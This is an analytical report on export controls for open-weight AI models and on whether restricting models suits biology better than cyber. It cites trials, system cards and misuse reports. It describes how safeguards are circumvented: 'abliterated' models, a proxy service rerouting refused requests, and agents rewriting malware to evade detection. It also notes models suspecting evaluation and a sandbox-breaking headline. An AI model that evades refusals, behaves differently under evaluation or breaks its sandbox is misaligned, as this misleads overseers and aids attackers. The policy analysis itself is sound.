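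### The companies' letter and Amodei's reply

Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* says some American officials had suggested going further during the summer by restricting Chinese open models, in retaliation for what they saw as Chinese developers training on the answers of American models. On July 24 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, published a letter against bans on open weights.

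In the letter, quoted in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the companies accepted that open models carry "real and distinct risks". On security, they argued that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect attacks, simulate them and respond. They also said that openness helps people find and fix vulnerabilities. Two days earlier, the startup investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies had sent a separate letter about competition. That letter cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders used open-weight models in their products, according to Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*.

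Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the July 24 letter within days. He disputed that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards, writing that "it seems at least as likely to me that the opposite will be true."

Both positions have some merit. Outside researchers can examine an open model much more closely than a closed one, and may learn how to build better safeguards. But anyone who downloads the model can remove those safeguards. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", which describes models altered so that they stop refusing requests. Amodei seems to be right on the narrow question of stopping a determined attacker.

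The companies' argument about defenders' access is stronger. Hugging Face's investigation of its break-in showed that defenders need a capable model they can run themselves, though not necessarily one that writes exploits as well as Mythos Preview. Both sides have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and Anthropic sells access to closed models.

One can agree with the letter's opposition to a ban and still want developers to test a model before publishing it. Tech Policy Press, for example, calls a ban a terrible idea but says that open models should have to meet the same duties to reduce risk as closed ones.

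### What China proposed

On October 16, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, to the country's list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a license. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) goes through the draft item by item.

The strictest cyber item is a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malicious code, adapts it to evade defenses, or automatically produces variants that security software won't detect. The ban applies if the technology meets certain performance thresholds and could attack critical information infrastructure, defense systems or core government systems. AI technology for finding vulnerabilities would need a license if it passed specified benchmarks.

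The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *技术出口目录修订*, attributes the difference to how the capabilities are used, since finding vulnerabilities helps defenders as well as attackers. The line will be hard to draw in practice, because defenders write exploits too. The condition about targets doesn't narrow the scope much either, because power companies and ministries run much of the same software as everyone else.

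A separate item requires a license to export the weights and other core technology of the most advanced models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes three thresholds, any of which triggers the requirement: at least 10^26 training operations, at least two trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten on some measure of performance or use. According to Epoch AI figures that ChinaTalk cites, no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold and four had passed the second. None of Z.ai's models had passed either. So a model like Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which caused more alarm about cyberattacks than any other open release, would need a license only if officials ranked it in the global top ten.

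How a model reaches foreign users matters as much as how capable it is.

| What a Chinese developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Exports technology covered by the malicious-code item | Banned |
| Exports vulnerability-finding technology above the benchmarks | License needed |
| Gives a foreign customer the weights of a restricted model | License needed |
| Publishes the weights of a restricted model | License needed, but it may be automatic |
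| Runs a restricted model on its own servers abroad | License needed, but it may be automatic |
| Lets foreigners use a restricted model through an app or programming interface | Not controlled |
| Exports AI technology that is already public | Not controlled |

Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that with an automatic license, a company could go ahead with an export after registering it. If officials grant these licenses generously, the draft controls will record open releases but prevent few of them.

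The draft would let foreigners use China's best models remotely but would have the government oversee the weights, whereas the American order in June cut foreigners off from two models whose weights had never left the country. On cyber risk, there is a good argument for the Chinese approach, because a developer can monitor hosted use and close an attacker's account, though this helps only if the developer does so.

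The exemption for public technology creates a bad incentive until the rule becomes final. ChinaTalk points out that a company can escape the license requirement by publishing its model before then. To monitor this period, the ministries required companies to register exports of the listed technologies from October 16. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases.

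The commerce ministry said that attack technology could threaten the security of China and other countries if criminals or other non-state actors got it. Charles Li, an analyst at the security firm TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees these abilities as strategic assets. The two motives are compatible, but an export ban fits Li's explanation better because it doesn't stop anyone inside China from using the technology, including hackers who work for the state.

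### Did offensive ability actually fall?

Tencent removed some cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba published the newest version of its flagship Qwen model without the full weights. Ding and Anderson report that these companies' recent models had weaker offensive abilities and better defensive ones, but they give no test results for either claim.

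A developer could plausibly remove a model's ability to attack software without weakening its ability to repair it. In tests by Heldt and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 repaired software about equally well, although Opus 5 was far better at attacking it. But the two models came from different companies and differed in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show that removing one ability would leave the other intact.

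A benchmark score might not show whether Moonshot removed K3.1 Pro's ability to complete exploits. The earlier Kimi K3 completed none on ExploitBench, so a zero for K3.1 Pro could also mean that the model never had the ability. A better experiment would give both models the same time and tools to attempt easier attack tasks that K3 could do, along with a set of repair tasks.

It would also have to test whether the change withstands further training. Xiaojian Li of the safety firm Fangcun AI told Ding and Anderson that keeping offensive material out of training is a cost-effective way to hinder attackers, but that no method removes the risk completely. An attacker with the weights could try to train the missing skill back in, much as Z.ai improved GLM-5.2's exploit writing with further training. Testers could give a skilled team a fixed budget to restore Hy4's abilities and report how much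 the team recovered.

Withholding weights avoids this problem, so Alibaba's decision is the more secure of the two approaches. It is less certain that the draft caused the decision, because a company that keeps its weights can also charge for access, and Alibaba might have wanted to do that anyway.

### Where export law has a hold

Khawam (2026) writes in the Lawfare legal article *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work "only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a stage that a product has to pass through, where officials can stop it.

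R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints, because officials can track objects by serial number. Chips are the clearest example, and software has no equivalent chokepoint. The November rule follows this logic. The largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10^25 operations. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, 750 chips would take about two years to complete a run of that size, and about 39 days to complete one a twentieth as large. So a Chinese company that stayed under the limit could hardly train a leading model from scratch on those chips, but it might well be able to make an existing open model better at writing exploits. It could also use chips it already has in China.

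A government could also require a license to publish a model's weights, and could base it on a test of what the model can do. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) recommends controls on specific dangerous abilities, such as consistently writing exploits for critical vulnerabilities, instead of on whole models. De Gregorio also suggests restricting only the parts of a model most useful for attacks and leaving the rest open, but admits that this is technically difficult. A test of exploit writing would have caught GLM-5.3, which the Chinese size thresholds miss.

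In the United States, such a license would raise a constitutional question, because courts are suspicious of rules that require the government's permission to publish. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) describes it as unclear whether weights count as speech, but still advises building free-speech protections into any licensing system. Just Security objects on practical grounds, arguing that export controls on open models would force developers to check their users' identities, which would end open access while doing little about domestic misuse.

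After a model is published, a government can still order a website to take it down or forbid companies to host it. This would make the model less convenient to get, but it wouldn't affect people who already have a copy.

### When another country publishes anyway

According to Lawfare, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after Washington's June order and advertised it as a model without borders. GLM-5.2 was much less capable than Mythos 5, so the release didn't give attackers what the order had denied them, but it did give foreign customers a reason to switch to a Chinese model. By then, Chinese models already handled about 61 percent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, according to National Law Review.

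How much a country gains by withholding a model's weights depends on who would publish next. Suppose developers in countries A, B and C could each publish the weights of an equally dangerous model, those in A in April, those in B in August and those in C the following February.

| Who holds back | When attackers can download such a model |
|---|---|
| Nobody | April |
| A only | August |
| B only | April |
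| A and B | February |

If country A holds back its models alone, it delays the next open model by four months. Country B achieves no delay by holding back alone, but the two together achieve ten months. The United States is roughly in A's position and China in B's. Leading American developers already keep their best weights private, mostly without any law requiring it, so China's export rules could now do the most to delay the next open model with strong offensive skills. An American ban on publishing weaker open models would barely affect attackers, who could download a better Chinese one, and Just Security expects that it would also push universities, startups and foreign governments toward Chinese models.

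China has reason to keep releasing open models, which have won its companies users around the world. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the draft as a signal that Beijing could stop these releases, not that it intends to. The two governments have been discussing AI safety, and KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* reports progress on a system for them to notify each other of dangerous AI incidents. Such a system would not commit either government to holding back models.

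An agreement of that kind would at least be easy to monitor. A country can hide a training run or a stock of vulnerabilities, but everyone would notice if it published a model, although by then attackers would have the model too.

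## How the argument fits biology and cyber

Developers restrict their best models because of the risk of biological weapons as well as cyberattacks. In November 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions, Claude Fable 5.2 for the public and Claude Mythos 5.2 for vetted users. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable blocks exploit writing and most biology research, and an older model answers those requests instead. Security professionals and life scientists can apply for fuller access through separate programs.

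Many people think restriction fits biology better than cyber, because a pathogen could kill far more people than a software flaw and nobody can patch the human body. State laws in America are also stricter on biology, covering expert help with a biological weapon but not help with an exploit that a person then uses. The case for restriction needs the same four premises in both domains, but the evidence for them is quite different.

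| Premise | Cyber | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives attackers real uplift | Good evidence for exploit writing and for faster attacks | No clear gain for novices in one trial of 2025 models, and mostly indirect evidence on newer ones |
| Defenders can't match the gain in time | Often false for large software makers, often true for slow-patching organizations | Probably true for a new pathogen, because a vaccine takes months |
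| Restriction keeps the capability from attackers for long enough | Just under five months for Mythos Preview | Probably also months, unless open-weight developers filter their training data |
| The benefit exceeds the cost | Less likely as open models catch up | Depends on a small, unmeasured chance of enormous harm |

### Making and delivering a countermeasure

A software maker can sometimes write a fix in a day and send it to millions of machines at almost no cost. Scientists can now design some vaccines nearly as quickly, as the online research summary *Bioweapons* notes, but testing and delivering them takes much longer. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorized it that December, after trials on tens of thousands of people. PHP's developers took 71 days to fix the flaws in their software,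 which was slow for software but only about a fifth of the time Moderna's vaccine took to go from design to authorization. Once a vaccine is authorized, a health service still has to manufacture it and inject people one at a time.

Defenders also have more control over software than over bodies. Lohn counts their control over the digital terrain where an attack takes place as a defensive advantage. For example, Mozilla could make a whole class of Firefox objects read-only, and OpenSSH's developers could put code where strangers couldn't reach it. Doctors cannot redesign the immune system in a comparable way, though a vaccine prepares it for a particular threat. They have more control over the buildings where people infect each other.

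Attackers and defenders share more of their tools in cyber than in biology. A security team can run an exploit on an isolated copy of its own software, see which flaw it uses, and then delete the copy. In biology, the same research can also lead to a vaccine or a weapon, but making a dangerous pathogen to test a defense creates a new risk because the pathogen could escape. Most doctors and biologists never need help making one, whereas nearly every serious security team needs to know whether the flaws in its software are exploitable.

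A cyberattack can take place entirely on computers, so a capable model can carry out most of it. A biological attacker needs materials, equipment and hands-on skill, which a model can't supply by giving good advice. This limits how much a model adds, and it gives governments other places to intervene. For instance, companies that sell synthetic DNA can check who is ordering what. Those checks work regardless of which model the customer used, but software has no equivalent supplier. The physical barrier to biological attacks could shrink if automated laboratories become cheap and accept remote customers.

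The damage from most cyberattacks is easier to undo than the damage from a biological attack. Lohn reports that many researchers consider the effects of past cyberattacks small and reversible, although this view may understate the harm from stolen information, which nobody can get back. A computer worm spreads by itself much as a biological virus does, but owners can disconnect their machines and restore them from backups. Some harm is still permanent, such as when a patient dies because a hospital's systems fail. Lohn also points out that cyberattacks could in principle cause disasters in almost any other domain.

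### A trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work comes from a randomized trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in an equipped lab in Massachusetts. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how scientists produce a virus, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off, and 76 to use the internet without AI.

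The main measure was how many participants completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). These results show no sign of uplift, but nine successes are too few for a precise estimate. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

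The tasks were much harder than Hong and colleagues had expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard calculation, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as this one had, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.

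After the trial they pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the chance of some benefit at about 85 percent. An analysis chosen after the results are in deserves less weight than a planned one, though several versions of the model gave similar answers. Other results also suggest modest help. In the task of growing cells, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded against 55 percent of the others, and they got there about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. (These steps are not 21 separate pieces of evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the early ones.)

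Models had beaten experts on written biology tests but helped novices little in the lab. Hong and colleagues suggest that an expert can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, while a novice often can't. The models did make many mistakes on a task that required exact details. Laboratory technique may also be easier to learn by watching someone. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and people who used AI more heavily did no better at growing cells.

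The trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real attack. Participants didn't have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project, so even the few who succeeded were a long way from being able to make a weapon. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Newer models can also operate specialized biological software. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that the combination may have abilities that don't show up when developers test either one alone. The Forum, an industry body, also helped pay for the trial but had no authority over how the researchers ran it.

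### What developers report about newer models

Developers tightened their biological safeguards before anyone had measured an effect like this. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra protections because they could not rule out through testing that the models would give novices meaningful help. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4 and called the decision precautionary. OpenAI did the same that July with its ChatGPT agent, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Failing to rule out a danger is a much weaker finding than observing one, and it happens more often as models do better on the tests.

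Under Anthropic's two thresholds, a model reaches CB-1 if it could help people make existing chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 if it could help them make new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, because the model's weaknesses limit how far it can replace scarce human experts.

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for Mythos 5.2 from a more revealing exercise, in which teams used the model to plan research on harmless substitute problems, apparently within 16 hours. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with Opus 5.5. But no report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated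 how original its ideas were.

If those estimates are right, the model did the desk work about seven times as fast, but its plans probably wouldn't have worked. Such plans are worth little to a novice but could be worth more to a trained scientist, who might discard the bad parts and keep the rest. So the newer evidence concerns a different attacker from the one in the trial, someone who has laboratory skills but lacks time or colleagues.

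Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear what result would cross it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company also revised the threshold in August. Outsiders therefore have trouble telling how close a model is to the threshold, or whether it has become stricter. Test results may also be getting less reliable. Help Net Security reports that the two 5.2 models said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated, which makes it harder to predict what they will do for a real user.

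### Attacks that leave victims

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described cases from both biology and cyber, and the cyber cases have victims. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organizations and stole over 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency. Its agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and rewrote the malware until it was no longer detected. In another case, criminals broke into one software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

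Even so, this evidence fits poorly with withholding the best models. Anthropic found malicious cyber activity only on its weaker models, not on Fable or Mythos. It also writes that AI's help with the rest of an attack is a more pronounced risk than its help with writing exploits, yet exploit writing was Anthropic's main reason for withholding Mythos Preview. The two positions are compatible if attackers write few exploits with Claude because they can't get the model that writes them best. But the observed harm came mostly from models that Anthropic sold to the public.

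The biology cases are much harder to interpret. All five involved working scientists, and CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic couldn't say whether they intended harm. The company said the cases were evidence of what its models can do, but not evidence that anyone would use that capability to make a weapon. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that the company counted about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning activity in one 30-day period. Some of that research may have been ordinary work on vaccines.

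When somebody breaks into a server, investigators can ask the owner whether the intruder had permission. In biology, a model's records of someone studying how a virus spreads look much the same whether or not that person has a good reason, so Anthropic could probably collect such cases for years without learning how many were dangerous.

Testing is easier in cyber as well. Testers can use real software with real flaws, and they find out within seconds whether an exploit works. AISI, the British institute, has tracked models' cyber abilities since 2023. In one Anthropic test, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 percent of 1,829 published vulnerabilities. Nobody could responsibly run the equivalent biological test, so researchers rely on written questions and harmless substitutes. The trial showed that written scores can be a poor guide to success in the lab.

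Defenders also learn from frequent attacks. CrowdStrike has recorded enough attacks by AI agents to see a trend and study the methods used. Biological attacks are rare. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, begins its history of attacks by rogue actors in 1984, when a cult contaminated salad bars in ten Oregon restaurants. If such attacks happen once a decade on average and a new model doubles the rate, the chance of seeing none for five years falls from about 61 percent to 37 percent. Five years without an attack would therefore be very weak evidence that the model was safe.

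Waiting for an attack would also be a terrible way to find out. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October, tries to draw some of the lessons in advance. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack of this kind might happen. These may help governments prepare, but most predictions about an attack can't be checked until it happens.

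### Leaving knowledge out of a model

Restricting Claude achieves less if attackers can use another model, and in biology they increasingly can. SaferAI, a nonprofit, put Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on both biological and cyber tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky tasks in either domain. CAISI also found that it blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models.

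*Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) describes one of Anthropic's biology cases, in which an intermediary service gave users in restricted regions access to Claude. If Claude rejected a request, the service sent it to models with looser safeguards. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator came back under new identities. CyberCartel's system rerouted rejected hacking requests in the same way.

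Developers could instead keep hazardous knowledge out of a model by removing certain documents from its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by filtering out text on dual-use biology before training. The resulting models did about as well as unfiltered ones on general tests but poorly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats. Their scores on those questions stayed low through 10,000 steps of further training intended to restore the knowledge, using 300 million tokens of text. This resistance matters for open-weight models, whose ordinary safeguards tend to fail after much less effort to remove them.

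Filtering the training text works in biology because the most hazardous knowledge is fairly specialized. A model can write a contract, debug a program or explain how vaccines work without having read the papers that would be most useful to a weapon maker. Filtering is less practical for hacking, which draws on general programming skill. A model has to understand mistakes like the one in FFmpeg to avoid them in new code or repair them in old code. Removing published exploits might slow a model down, but a good programmer can work out much of what they contain.

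Models can also practice hacking. Lohn notes that useful cyber training data is easy to generate because everything happens on computers. Z.ai improved GLM-5.2's exploit writing with practice tasks, and a computer can grade thousands of attempts at such tasks an hour. If a developer leaves biological knowledge out of a model's training data, anyone who wants to restore it needs the missing documents or a laboratory, where one attempt may take days.

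Filtering has limits in biology too. *Deep Ignorance* found that a filtered model could still use hazardous information when a user supplied it in the prompt, so filtering does less against an attacker who already has the relevant papers. The paper also tested whether filtered models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, which is a small amount for a well-funded group.

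There is less evidence about models that learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that the makers of two such models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left large sets of data on viruses out of training. Further training on the excluded data can restore some of the risky abilities, but researchers don't yet know how much work this takes or whether it is easier with larger models.

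The same paper describes a way to concentrate hazardous knowledge in a small part of a model during training, so that the developer can remove that part. The developer could then publish the reduced model and give the complete one to vetted scientists. If the method proves reliable, it would suit biology very well. It would be less useful for cyber, because the removed part would overlap with the programming skill that most customers pay for.

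### Does restriction really fit biology better?

Comparing a vaccine with a Firefox update makes cyber defense look faster than it often is. Firefox updates itself, but a factory controller or an infusion pump may run for 15 years on software that nobody will ever fix. Attackers can exploit a newly discovered flaw in such a machine until it is replaced, which may take much longer than the year in which a vaccine could be developed.

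Some biological defenses, like memory-safe programming languages, work before anyone has identified the threat. Air filters remove airborne particles whichever germ they carry, and *Bioweapons* mentions a type of ultraviolet light that kills germs in occupied rooms. Suppose each person with a new virus infects 1.5 others on average. Cleaner air that prevented 40 percent of those infections would reduce that to 0.9, and the outbreak would shrink. If each person instead infected three others, the same equipment would reduce that to 1.8. The outbreak would still grow, but more slowly, which would give vaccine makers more time.

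Such defenses also have a patch gap, because someone has to pay for them and install them building by building. Anthropic (2026) has asked governments to invest in resilience against both kinds of attack. If governments did so for a decade, the case for restricting biological models would weaken, much as the case for withholding a cyber model weakens when defenders install fixes. But attackers' advantage in biology would fade over years instead of months.

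Restricting models does less harm in biology than in cybersecurity in one respect, because fewer people need the most dangerous biological help and most of them work for institutions that a developer can check. The people who defend software include unpaid volunteers all over the world. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026) reports that Andy Weber, a former American defense official, wants only trusted researchers to have models with this level of biological skill. But deciding whom to trust is hard. The people in Anthropic's five cases were working scientists, and one application described its researchers as civilians although Anthropic linked the work to a military institute.

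Restrictions have also blocked a lot of harmless biology. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms, while still barring risky work in areas such as virology. Anthropic had decided that most of what it had been blocking was safe to allow. Fable 5.2 then blocked about 40 percent fewer biology requests than the version before it. The early filters probably hindered researchers a good deal and added little safety.

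Severity is the best reason to think restriction fits biology better than cyber. A cyberattack can do billions of dollars in damage and kill people, but a contagious pathogen could kill millions, and nobody could recall it once it spread. If releasing a model raised the yearly chance of a pandemic with 10 million deaths by 1 in 100,000, the expected loss would be 100 lives a year. If it raised the chance by 1 in 1,000, the expected loss would be 10,000 lives a year. Neither the trial of novices nor Anthropic's tests of experts can distinguish between those two increases.

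For biology, the argument depends mainly on how much caution an unmeasured risk deserves. Caution seems reasonable when the worst outcome is this bad and permanent, at least for the narrow set of requests that most researchers never make. It doesn't justify blocking most of biology, and it would be easier to defend with better evidence. A larger trial using 2026 models, with trained biologists as well as novices, would be a far smaller burden than a year of unnecessary restrictions. If the models didn't help the trained biologists, developers would have good reason to allow more biology requests.

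Cyberattacks would probably do less harm than biological attacks, and the evidence of that harm is much better, but most of that evidence also suggests that withholding a model helps only for a limited time. Mozilla's engineers say that each round of searching Firefox with a new Claude model has left fewer and subtler bugs. Yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1, so even Firefox still has flaws to find.
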